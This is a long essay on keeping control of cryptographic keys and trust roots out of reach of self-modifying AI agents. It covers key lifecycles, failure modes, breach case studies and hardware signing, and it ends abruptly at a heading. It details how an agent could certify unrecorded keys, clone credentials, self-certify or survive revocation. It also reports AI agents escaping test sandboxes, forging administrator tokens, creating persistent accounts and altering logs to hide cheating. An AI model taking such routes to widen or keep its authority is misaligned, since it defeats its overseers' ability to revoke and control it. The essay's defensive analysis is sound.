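# Keeping Control of Cryptographic Keys Outside Self-Modifying AI Systems

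## Keys, credentials and AI systems that change themselves

Cryptographic keys are large numbers that computers use to sign and encrypt data. Banks, cloud providers and code repositories use them to determine who is making a request and what the requester may do. Increasingly, the requester is an AI agent, a program built around a language model that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Some agents can now change their own code, tools or memory, or build a successor that replaces them. If such a system decides which keys others accept as proof of its identity and authority, it can in effect renew or widen its own permissions. Leaving that decision to somebody outside the system allows it to change almost everything about itself without gaining authority.

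A manufacturing company might use a coding agent that maintains its purchasing software, deploys new versions of itself, and may pay suppliers up to 100 units. The bank's payment service receives only a network message requesting a payment of 60 units to a supplier. It must establish whether the message came from the agent, whether the agent still has permission to make payments, and whether 60 units is within the limit.

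### Key pairs, certificates and the trust root

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. A signing algorithm takes a message and the private key and produces a signature, a short string that anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature on the payment order therefore shows that someone with access to the agent's private key signed exactly that order. It does not show who signed it or whether the agent's code has changed since yesterday.

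A public key also does not identify its owner. A certificate is a signed statement that binds the key to a named owner, usually with an expiry date and a list of permitted uses. The issuer signs the certificate, and the verifier, here the payment service, relies on it. To check the issuer's signature, the verifier needs the issuer's public key, which may itself come with a certificate from a higher issuer. This chain of trust must end at a trust root, a key that the verifier accepts without further proof. In the purchasing example, the company's root key might sign a certificate for an internal issuing service, the issuing service signs one for the agent, and the agent signs the payment order.

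NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the trust root a "trust anchor" in its *Recommendation for Key Management*. The root's public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be genuine, because everything below it depends on it. The root's certificate is normally self-signed, meaning it is signed with the private key that matches the public key it contains, so nobody can verify the named identity from the certificate alone. Verifiers therefore have to get their roots another way. Browsers and operating systems come with a list installed, and other applications can sometimes add to it. NIST warns travellers who use a library or hotel computer that they are implicitly trusting all the software on it, including any roots someone else installed. Similarly, the payment service's check of the agent is only as reliable as the list of roots in the service's own configuration.

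A credential is a signed statement about who a system is or what it may do, and a certificate is one kind. Many online services instead rely on bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for anyone who has them. A copy found in a log file or an agent's memory works as well as the original. Anyone presenting a credential tied to a key must also produce a fresh signature with the matching private key, so a thief who steals the credential cannot use it unless they can also copy the private key.

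### The life of a key

The fifth revision of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, from May 2020, is the version in force. The sixth revision (Barker and Barker, 2025) adds newer algorithms and reworks the material on storage, but NIST's *Key Management* page still lists it as a draft. The fifth revision sorts keys into six states (pre-activation, active, suspended, deactivated, compromised and destroyed) and four phases, and a key may never return to an earlier phase. Here it is easier to follow a key through what people do with it.

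The first step is generating the key, which NIST requires to be done in a validated cryptographic module. For signing keys, NIST recommends that the owner generate the pair instead of receiving it from someone else. This supports non-repudiation, because an owner who alone has ever held the private key cannot easily blame another party for a signature. NIST's "owner" can be a device or a process, usually with a human sponsor who helps it to obtain and manage keys. The standard therefore already allows software to generate its own keys, and favours this for signing keys.

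Before signing a certificate, the issuer must next establish who owns the key, what it is for, that it is mathematically valid, and that the applicant has the private key. To check possession, the issuer can send the applicant some data to sign and verify the signature with the public key. Without this proof of possession, the issuer may bind the key to the wrong party.

The key then stays in use until its planned lifetime ends, unless someone suspends it, for example while investigating a possible theft. Rotation replaces it with a new key that does the same job. NIST gives three reasons for rotating a key: it may have been compromised, its lifetime is nearly over, or its owner wants to limit how much data depends on one key. NIST also forbids US federal applications to compute the new key from the old one, because anyone who obtained one key and knew the method could compute all the later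 ones.

The move to post-quantum cryptography is a further reason to rotate keys. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST plans to move products and services off algorithms that a quantum computer could break. A signing key made for an old algorithm cannot simply carry over to a new one, so self-modifying agents need a procedure for replacing their keys and cannot each rely on one permanent key.

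Revocation withdraws a credential before it expires. The hard part is telling everyone who might rely on it. Issuers publish lists of revoked certificates or run a service that answers queries about a certificate's status. Destruction permanently removes the private key, and NIST calls for making every copy unrecoverable. People can keep the public key to check old signatures.

All of this depends on somebody knowing which keys exist. NIST requires organisations to record every certificate when it is created, because many have installed certificates without noting who held the private key or where, and then had outages when one expired. If an agent can get keys certified on its own, a gap in the inventory becomes a security problem too.

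### Making a key and getting it accepted

Any program can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, with a few lines of code and nobody's permission. The purchasing agent could generate a million key pairs and still be unable to make a payment, because the payment service accepts none of them. A company that wants to limit its agent can therefore restrict the agent's power to get keys accepted and largely leave key generation alone.

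"Access to keys" is too coarse a phrase for this, since it covers four rights that need not go together.

- Using a key means being able to get things signed with it. The agent can have this right without ever seeing the private key, if it passes each payment order to a separate device or service that signs and returns the result.
- Copying a key means having the private key itself. Whoever has a copy can sign anywhere, in several places at once, and after the original system has shut down. Nobody can reliably take a copy back, so the only remedy is to make verifiers stop accepting the key.
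- Having a new key certified means being able to make verifiers accept a key they have never seen. An agent with this right can survive the revocation of any particular key, and it can equip a successor or a copy.
- Changing the trust root means deciding where the chain of trust ends. Whoever can add a root to the payment service's list can set up an issuer and certify any key for any amount, without asking the company's own issuer for anything.

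Keeping control of keys outside the system means letting the agent use a key within limits while other people or machines hold the remaining rights. These rights are hard to separate because one can confer another. Anyone who can copy a key can also use it. Being able to use a key can also make it possible to get a new one certified. In a renewal shortcut that NIST describes, the owner signs the request for a new certificate with a key that the same issuer has already certified. NIST still expects the issuer to verify that the owner remains authorised to have a certificate. If the issuer skips this check, perhaps because renewals are frequent and nearly always routine, anyone who can sign with the current key can get a new one certified.

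The agent can gain control of the trust root through ordinary software maintenance. Suppose the company runs its own gateway in front of the bank, and the gateway reads its list of accepted roots from a file in the repository that the agent maintains. The agent can then change the trust root by committing an edit, even though nobody meant to grant it that right and no permission record lists it.

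### Systems that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts from one coding agent, a frozen language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent gets a proposal for an improvement, drawn from the logs of its own test runs, and implements it in its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive; otherwise the system discards it.

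After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a human engineer might add, such as finer-grained file editing, several attempts at each task, and a second model call to choose the best attempt. When the original agent made all the modifications, the gains tapered off early, so self-modification accounted for some of the improvement.

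The system could not, however, alter the language model, the rules for choosing parents or the way the archive worked. The agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and none were deployed in real development environments. The results show that a program can usefully rewrite itself, but not what such a program would do with a company's payment credentials. The archive's design does affect how credentials should be issued, because it holds many working versions of the agent at once, related by descent. A certificate made out to "the agent" would leave it unclear which versions may spend the 100 units.

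Later systems have raised the scores and left less of the agent fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025 changed the search to pick parents by how well their descendants perform, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists it at 56.7% on a 60-task SWE-bench subset, but with a different underlying model, so the score is only loosely comparable with the earlier 50%. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from several of its own runs together, or from another lineage's attempt at the same task. Rewriting only the software around an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same rewritten software scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent's abilities can now change greatly without any change to its model, and an issuer that identified agents by model name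 would miss those changes.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made one of the fixed parts editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a handwritten step generated the instructions for each improvement. A hyperagent contains that machinery in the same editable program as everything else, so it can change how it modifies itself. Across coding, paper review, robotics and the grading of mathematics, these agents built themselves features such as persistent memory and performance tracking, and the gains carried over from one domain to another. The agents could not change the language models or the evaluation procedure. Parent selection was also fixed in the main experiments, although an appendix reports early attempts to make it editable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *HELIX* (2026) instead evolves the model and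 the software around it together.

These are all research systems, but the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from prototypes into deployment. The purchasing agent is a small step beyond what already runs in laboratories.

### Which parts can change, and who would notice

Ren and colleagues divide an agent into a model and a scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are typically quick and fairly easy to undo, while changes to the model's weights are slower and last longer. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) instead divides the agent into layers and asks how easily an outsider could see each one change. He also gives each layer a "governance load", g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05), where μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it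 affects later behaviour, r is how reversible it is and o is how observable it is.

| Layer | What it holds | How visible a change is | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model | Only through behaviour | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Trained defaults and refusals | Only through behaviour | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | Role prompts and character files | High | 0.02 |
| Memory | Stored experience and how the agent retrieves it | Medium | 0.61 |
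| Weights | Fine-tuning that the agent's own activity brings about | Very low | 0.90 |

Tallam chose the input values by hand as illustrations, so the figures are not measurements, but the ranking is still plausible. An agent may edit its role prompt every day, but a reviewer can read and reverse each edit, whereas few reviewers could tell what a fine-tuning run had done. The scheme has no separate layers for tools and code. They probably belong near the visible end, since a reviewer can compare two versions line by line, at least when there are few enough changes to read.

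Tallam also tested whether undoing a visible change restores the earlier behaviour. Tallam gave an agent a new self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the old one. A second model scored how strongly the decisive trait showed in five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the reversal, so 68% of the shift remained.

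That result came from one model family and a handful of tasks. A follow-up with two model families and 240 responses again found that most of the change survived. But it had no condition that also cleared the memory, and Tallam concedes that any disturbance of the model's context might have produced the same pattern. I consider the effect likely but its size unknown.

 

This is a problem for certificate issuers. If the purchasing agent misbehaves and the company restores last month's prompt and code, the restored agent may pass every check against its old certificate and still behave differently because of what it has stored since. Certificates tied to an agent's list of tools would not reflect the difference either.

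Perrier (2026) observes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that ordinary software gets its identity from outside, through source control, deployment pipelines, signed evidence of what is running, and institutional records. A system that can edit its own evaluators, its model of itself and the tests others use to recognise it begins to act on that machinery too. In Perrier's algebra, a stable identity requires some structure that the system's updates leave intact. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine have one because their designers keep the benchmark fixed. The issuer's records and the trust root can serve as that structure for the purchasing agent. Even if the agent replaces its prompt, memory, code and weights within a week, the payment service can still hold it to 100 units, as long as none of those changes affects the records or the list of roots.

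## What goes wrong when a system controls its own keys

The company could let the purchasing agent manage its own keys to avoid delays. The agent deploys new versions of itself several times a week, every version and helper program needs a credential, and having a person approve each one by hand would soon delay deployments. So the company gives the agent a certificate that lets it sign certificates for others, and sets the issuing service to grant every renewal the agent requests. This can fail in four ways, and a mistake in a rewritten deployment script can cause any of them, even if the agent isn't malicious.

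### Four failures

An untracked key is one that verifiers accept but the issuer has no record of. Suppose the agent writes a helper to pay freight invoices overnight, then generates a key pair for it and signs its certificate. The agent does this with one of the four rights, the right to have a new key certified. The step that should report the certificate to the company has not worked since the last rewrite, so the company doesn't know the helper exists. The payment service then receives an order for 40 units with a valid signature, an unexpired certificate and a chain that ends at the company's root. Nothing in the order shows that the helper is unrecorded, so the service correctly pays under its own rules.

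Cloned authority requires only the right to copy a key. The agent starts a second instance of itself to clear a backlog, and the start-up script copies the private key along with everything else. Both instances look like one customer to the payment service, perhaps with two network addresses, which is ordinary in a data centre. If each instance tracks only its own spending, together they can spend 200 units. Zhu and Wang (2026) use this case in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* to show that checking versions one at a time is not enough. The payment service could catch this by counting the spending per key itself. Even then, the company could not tell from the signatures which instance had sent a disputed order.

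In self-certification, a changed version vouches for itself. The company requires every new version to pass a set of tests before it gets a certificate. The agent rewrites the code that chooses suppliers, runs the tests (which are in the repository it maintains), signs a statement that the new version passed, and attaches the statement to its renewal request. The agent was authorized only to use its current key, but if the issuer renews on that signature alone, the agent can also get new keys certified. The payment service then receives a new certificate from the company's own issuer, which looks at least as trustworthy as the old one.

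Requiring more signatures does not necessarily help. Zhu and Wang describe a candidate version approved by several certifiers with different names, all of them under the candidate's control. Their protocol prevents this by keeping the register of who controls each certifier where the agents cannot rewrite it. They prove that this works if the records are authenticated. Their prototype implements no public-key signatures, so it tests only the protocol's logic, and whoever deploys it must supply the authentication.

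Often the agent does not have to ask for a new certificate. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, reviews existing identity systems for agents and concludes that certificates stay valid when an agent's tools change. In one example, an agent certified to write code and run unit tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its certificate still works. Zhou proposes that any change to the model or tools should invalidate the certificate until a person or an organisation authorises the agent again.

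The fourth failure, bypassed revocation, appears when the company tries to fix the other three. Someone notices odd payments and revokes the agent's certificate, but the payments continue.

### Why revoking one key can leave others working

Before the company revoked the agent's key, K0, the agent had used it to sign certificates for two helpers. The issuer has a record of the first helper's key, K1, because the agent reported it, but has no record of the second helper's key, K2. The agent had held the right to have new keys certified. What happens now depends on how the payment service checks certificates.

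| What the company and the payment service do | K0 | K1 | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke K0; check only the certificate presented | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Revoke every key on record; check only the certificate presented | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Revoke K0; check every certificate in the chain | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Revoke K0; accept only keys on record | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
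| Remove the root | Refused | Refused | Refused |

When the issuer revokes keys one by one, it can revoke only those in its records. Any other key that the payment service accepts will still work. In the example, the service accepts K0, K1 and K2, but the issuer has records of only K0 and K1, so K2 still works after the issuer revokes the other two. Revoking keys one by one can shut the agent out completely only if every accepted key is on record.

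Checking the whole chain helps because revoking K0 then disables every key whose only route to the root runs through K0, even if nobody recorded that key. Only unrecorded keys that do not depend on a recorded key survive. An agent can easily obtain one, because many online services let a logged-in customer register a second key on the same account. If the agent used K0 to register K2 this way, K2 would not depend on K0 or even on the company's root, and the measure in the last row of the table would not stop it either. The payment service would have to compare its own list of keys with the issuer's records and remove any the issuer could not account for.

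That comparison with the records accepts only keys that someone has vouched for, whereas ordinary revocation accepts any key that nobody has objected to. A therefore shrinks to the part of it that lies inside R. However, an incomplete record now blocks legitimate payments, and the payment service cannot operate when it cannot reach the records.

### Three intrusions by human attackers

Browsers worldwide accepted certificates issued by DigiNotar, a Dutch company. An intruder got into its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security firm Fox-IT, describes how the company tried to clean up. A routine check on 19 July found 128 rogue certificates, which DigiNotar revoked at once. It found 129 more the next day, revoked another 75 on 27 July, and on 29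 July revoked one for Google's domain that it had missed. The company then believed it had contained the intrusion.

A month later a user in Iran reported a browser warning about a Google certificate. DigiNotar had signed it, but its serial number was not in DigiNotar's records. By the time DigiNotar revoked the certificate, attackers had used it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), counts 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. It includes a non-exhaustive list of 531 rogue certificates.

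DigiNotar illustrates the set argument. Its certificate-status service followed the standard of the time and returned "good" for serial numbers it did not recognise. On 1 September it began returning "revoked" for them, which is the reversed default described above. This might still fail, because Fox-IT found that the issuing software might be able to produce a rogue certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. A record therefore has to identify the key itself. Fox-IT concluded that the only sound course was to revoke everything from the affected issuers and remove them from the trust lists, even though this would also invalidate customers' genuine certificates.

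DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing its keys. Once staff had activated a key with a smartcard, anyone in control of the server could have certificates signed with it, so the intruder did not need to copy the keys. Anyone who can use a certificate issuer's key can also have new keys certified.

The purchasing company's internal issuer may serve a dozen verifiers and can reconfigure all of them in an afternoon, whereas DigiNotar could not reach the millions of browsers that relied on it. Public certificate logs, created after the breach, address that harder problem. But the company is worse off than DigiNotar in how soon its keys could be misused, because an agent with permission to sign certificates has from the first day a position that DigiNotar's intruder needed three weeks to reach.

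In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers attached new credentials to identities that their victims already knew. They first inserted malicious code into Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds, and the altered file carried a valid SolarWinds signature. According to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector Organizations*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), they then added tokens and certificates to existing applications in victims' Microsoft cloud accounts. A victim who checked the list of applications would have found nothing new. The added credentials are like the K2 that somebody registered directly on the account, so an inventory has to list every key of every owner.

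In some networks, the attackers also compromised the certificate that signs login tokens, then created tokens that CISA calls "unauthorized but valid". Whoever holds the signing key chooses how long each token lasts, so short lifetimes offer no protection against them. Microsoft reported that the attackers also added new federation trusts, which tell a service to accept logins authenticated by another identity provider. Adding such a trust changes the trust root, in the terms used here.

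CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* adds that the attackers sometimes created an application, possibly used it to add a credential to a different application, and soon deleted it. The campaign had been running since at least March 2020, nine months before its discovery, but standard licences kept audit logs for only 90 days, so records of early additions could have expired. CISA warned that fixing individual servers and accounts would probably not remove the attackers, and that victims should treat the whole identity trust store as compromised.

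The SolarWinds attackers hid their work, and they first gained administrative powers that a purchasing agent should not have. An agent might register a second key openly, as a backup in case a rotation goes wrong. That key would be much easier to find, but until somebody looked for it, it would survive revocation of the first key just as well as a hidden one.

The Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023 shows that complete records are not enough. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group it links to China, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The group used the key to forge tokens for the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*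 (2024), an official US inquiry, called the intrusion preventable.

Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021. But it still rotated consumer keys by hand, and it stopped rotating them altogether after a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, so the key stayed valid. No system alerted staff to the age of keys still in use. The key should also have worked only for consumer mail, but Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one place without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart. As a result, some business services accepted tokens signed with either kind of key.

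The forged tokens all depended on one key, so they stopped working when Microsoft finally invalidated it and cleared the cached data derived from it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses about the theft and still could not determine how or when it happened. A company in that position knows that someone had enough access to copy a key, but not who else has a copy or which other keys were taken with it.

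Storm-0558 was an outside attacker, and Microsoft's own part was neglect. The closest parallel with an AI system is the postponed key rotation. Microsoft understandably stopped rotating keys after a rotation caused an outage. An agent that controlled its own key rotation would often have equally good reasons to keep an old key for another month, and a reviewer would struggle to tell whether the agent was delaying sensibly or trying to keep its access.

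### What AI systems have done with credentials

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to find the answers to their test tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents repeatedly gained control of an internal service that supplied software packages to the test machines. In late June they obtained administrator credentials for it and created persistent accounts. On 5 July OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. On 13 July, by the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents took the key that the rebuilt service used to sign administrator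 tokens and forged their own tokens, which the service accepted. On 19 July agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and made another administrator token. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to leave a hidden program in the service, because they could produce new credentials whenever they wanted. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

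In another part of the incident, an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private file. The agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Other developers have reported less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude reached real systems even though its instructions said the exercise had no internet access. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the models got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and services that required no login. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, according to SecurityWeek. Axios reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

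None of these disclosures shows an AI system generating a new key and getting a verifier to trust it. OpenAI's agents copied an issuer's key, used it to make tokens, and created accounts. The nearest case may be when they used stolen credentials to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network. Some network software registers a new key for each machine it admits, but OpenAI's account of that step mentions only the stolen credentials. The disclosures also don't involve an agent that rewrote itself and then extended its own permissions.

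The missing step is small, however, because in a system built on certificates, someone who holds the issuer's signing key certifies a new key with the same operation that OpenAI's agents used to make a token. The accounts they created also had much the same effect as untracked keys, because each was a way in that no administrator had approved. The July rebuild is weaker evidence for the set argument than it looks, because OpenAI attributes the agents' return to weaknesses they found in the rebuilt service and does not report that an old credential had survived. The token of 19 July fits the argument better, since a copied key outlasted the agents that took it and was used by others that had no part in the theft.

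How far this applies to ordinary deployments is uncertain. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is a poor basis for letting an agent certify keys, because a self-modifying agent may rewrite those instructions and that software.

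### Could the system keep an honest record?

A defender of self-managed keys might accept the set argument but answer that the agent should record every key it makes. Every accepted key would then be on record, and the company could revoke them all. The agent is well placed to do this because it can record each key as it creates it, and software does not forget such steps the way people do.

This works as long as the agent works. But the company needs the record most when it has stopped trusting the agent, and a record that omits K2 looks exactly like the record of an agent that never made K2. Fox-IT met this problem at DigiNotar, where most of the logs were on servers that the intruder controlled. The investigators could learn something from suspicious entries but nothing from their absence, because the intruder had deleted or altered records.

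A self-modifying agent can also lose entries from its list of keys without being dishonest. If it restores last week's memory, it also restores last week's list, which lacks the keys it has made since. A rewrite can change the list's format so that the next version skips part of it. Two instances that start from the same memory will keep separate lists, each incomplete. In all these cases, the agent could sign a false statement that its record was complete without intending to deceive.

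OpenAI found that during the tests behind the Hugging Face incident, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors used, which the models could not reach. OpenAI saw little sign that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers.

An agent's own list of keys is still useful, because it takes almost no effort to produce and any difference between it and the issuer's list is a reason to investigate. The company can also make the outside register complete by having the payment service refuse any key that is not in it. The agent may then write the entries itself, since any key it leaves out will not work. But it must not be able to alter or delete entries, and somebody else must decide which entries count as approved, or the agent could register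 any number of keys.

### Oversight inside the overseen system

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, makes a more general case against letting a system oversee itself. He argues that governing is a relation between two parties, so a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing at all, and a licence that a driver issues to himself is not a licence. He considers the objection that some activities still count when self-directed, since a self-driving car still drives and a selfie is still a photograph. He answers that transport and photography produce a result no matter who performs them, while refereeing, licensing and auditing depend on an authority that does not come from the party being judged.

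The licence comparison fits keys well. If the purchasing agent signs a statement that it may spend 100 units, the signature proves to the payment service only that the agent has a key. But an argument from the meaning of a word cannot establish how often self-oversight fails or how much damage follows. The comparison with sport is also less clear than it seems, because ultimate frisbee teams normally play without a referee and call their own fouls. This works largely because the opposing team, which has different interests, can contest each call. Similarly, a self-signed root certificate is trusted only because the verifier's operator chose to install it.

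A better reason for Sawaf's conclusion than definition is that a check inside the agent can fail together with the agent. Suppose one new version in ten is faulty, and an independent test passes 95% of sound versions and 20% of faulty ones. After a pass, the chance that the version is faulty drops from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose the agent runs the test itself, and the rewrite that caused the fault also changed the test so that faulty versions pass as often as sound ones. The chance after a pass is still 10%, so the issuer has learned nothing. Most cases will fall between these two, because many rewrites leave the test alone, so a self-check usually provides some information. But the issuer cannot tell from the result which case it has. OpenAI reached a compatible conclusion after its incident, advising that security controls be independent of one another and that defenders expect models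 to attack the controls.

Sawaf concedes that checks inside a system have an advantage, because serious oversight needs access to the system's inner workings and outsiders usually lack it. He therefore proposes a judgment layer that connects to the running system but remains structurally separate from it. Issuing keys requires less access than judging behaviour. The issuer must know which version of the system is requesting a key, who authorised that version and what it may do, but often does not need to understand how the agent reasons.

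Sawaf also sets a stricter standard than preventing the four failures requires. He objects to oversight under the authority of the same organisation that builds and profits from the system, which would rule out the manufacturing company's own issuing service. His objection concerns who should supervise the company, whereas preventing the four failures depends more on what the agent can write to. The issuing service can be in the same building as the agent, provided the agent cannot change its code, records or approvals. Having a separate firm run the service on another continent would not be enough if the agent could read a file containing the service's administrator password.

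## Keeping private keys where the system cannot copy them

Hardware can take away only one of the four rights over keys, the right to copy them. A program that does its own signing must load the private key into memory, where other code with the same permissions can read it. If a separate device had held the signing key that OpenAI's agents took from the package service, the agents could still have had tokens signed while they controlled the service, but they could not have copied the key.

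Many companies keep secrets such as private keys in a software vault, which gives them out on request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that the key still ends up in the memory of a running program. Agents are especially exposed to theft because they read text from strangers and may follow instructions hidden in it, an attack known as prompt injection. The same paper reports that in early 2026 a single malicious email extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, running AI tools already installed there to help with the search.

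### Four ways to sign without seeing the key

A hardware security module (HSM), the kind of device DigiNotar used, is a tamper-resistant computer that generates keys and signs with them internally. It is usually a network appliance or a plug-in card. One module can serve many programs, and the company can keep it in a locked room, managed by staff who have nothing to do with the agent.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip found in most modern PCs and many servers. It usually keeps its keys on the computer's disk, encrypted so that a thief who copies the disk cannot use them without that chip. Programs reach the chip through the operating system, so the operating system decides which of them can request a signature.

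"Secure enclave" can mean two things. Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor inside its phones and computers. Intel SGX and AWS Nitro Enclaves instead isolate part of a larger computer so that even its administrator cannot read what is inside. A small signing program runs in the isolated part with the key and answers requests from outside. Code inside the enclave can still read the key, so if the company moved the whole purchasing agent into the same enclave, the agent could read the key even though everyone outside could not.

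With a cloud signing service, the provider holds the key, often in its own HSMs. The agent sends each request over the network with a login credential, and the provider checks the account's permissions before signing. The company can withdraw permission at any time without touching the agent's computer. But if the login credential is a bearer token, anyone who copies it can also request signatures.

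### One payment order through PKCS#11

Programs can access most of these devices through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface maintained by the industry body OASIS. The *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) explains the model behind it. Suppose the purchasing agent needs the company's HSM to sign a payment order for 60 units.

1. The agent's program opens a session with the device and receives a session handle, a number such as 7 that identifies the connection.
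2. It logs in, normally with a PIN. The standard distinguishes this ordinary user from a security officer, who sets up the device and the user's PIN but cannot use the private keys.
3. It searches for the payment key and receives an object handle, say 12. This number contains nothing of the key, and in another program the number 12 may refer to a different object or to none.
4. It calls a function named C_SignInit with the session handle, the signing algorithm and the key handle. The key must have a setting that permits signing, according to Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, which reproduces an older version of the text.
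5. It calls C_Sign with the payment order, or with a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the order changes. The device computes the signature internally and returns it. For a 2048-bit RSA key, the signature is 256 bytes long.

The agent attaches the signature to the order and sends both to the payment service, which checks them as if the agent had signed with its own key.

Two settings keep the key inside the device, and nobody can switch either off later. A "sensitive" key can never leave in readable form, and an "unextractable" key cannot leave even when encrypted. OASIS warns that malicious software on the same computer could capture the PIN or change commands on their way to the device, but neither attack reveals a sensitive key.

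The five steps don't give the device any way to recognize a payment. It would sign an order for 60,000 units in the same way, and if it receives only a hash, it could not read the amount. Once a user has logged in, PKCS#11 does not restrict which of the device's operations that user may perform. Some products can track how often a key is used. Thales' *Signing and MACing functions*, documentation from an HSM manufacturer, describes an optional counter on each key that increases every time a program begins a signature. The company could compare that counter with the number of payments it knows about.

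The PIN therefore needs almost as much protection as the key. A child process has to log in for itself, so the helper that the agent wrote for freight invoices could not use the agent's session. But the helper could log in with the same PIN if the agent keeps that PIN in a configuration file. A logged-in program can also open a session with write access and create new keys on the device, which would add unneeded entries to the inventory even if nobody certified them. It is safer to give the PIN to a small signing program that runs under a separate account and passes on only signing requests.

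### What each arrangement assumes

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of security protocols for agents in which every key is used through such a signing program, called a kernel. The agent's code works only with handles. The paper also defines three tiers of protection for the key itself, which cover some of the arrangements above.

| Where the key is | Tier in Zou and colleagues | What it protects against | What it assumes |
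|---|---|---|---|
| A file that one account may read | 1, moderate | Programs running under other accounts | The agent runs under another account and cannot become administrator |
| The operating system's keychain | 2, good | Theft of the disk, and programs the keychain refuses | The operating system is sound, and the keychain never releases the key to the agent |
| An enclave | 3, strong | The computer's administrator too | The processor is sound, and the agent runs outside the enclave |
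| A TPM | None of its own | Copying, even by an administrator | The operating system passes on requests only from the signing program |
| An HSM | None of its own | Copying by anyone who controls the agent's computer | The company controls the logins and the backups |
| A cloud signing service | None of its own | Copying by anyone who controls the agent's computer | The provider is reliable, and the agent cannot change the account's permissions |

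Zou and colleagues state that the key stays within a trust boundary at every tier. At the first tier, this depends entirely on how the company has set up its accounts. If the agent and the signing program run under the same account, the agent can open the key file. A self-modifying agent may cause this by accident, since the deployment script it maintains might determine which account each program uses.

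The middle tier also covers keychains that protect keys differently. Zou and colleagues describe the keychain as backed by hardware, but some keychains release the key to the program that requests it. Ganesan uses four levels: software keys at level 0, keystores without hardware isolation at level 1, dedicated hardware such as a TPM at level 2, and an isolated environment that also contains the agent's code at level 3. An issuer would probably find these levels more useful, because copying the key stops being possible roughly between levels 1 and 2. Level 3 needs care because, as explained above, isolating the agent from its host does not isolate the key from the agent. Both scales are their designers' judgments, and neither paper measures how well any level resists attack.

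### Proving that a key was born inside a device

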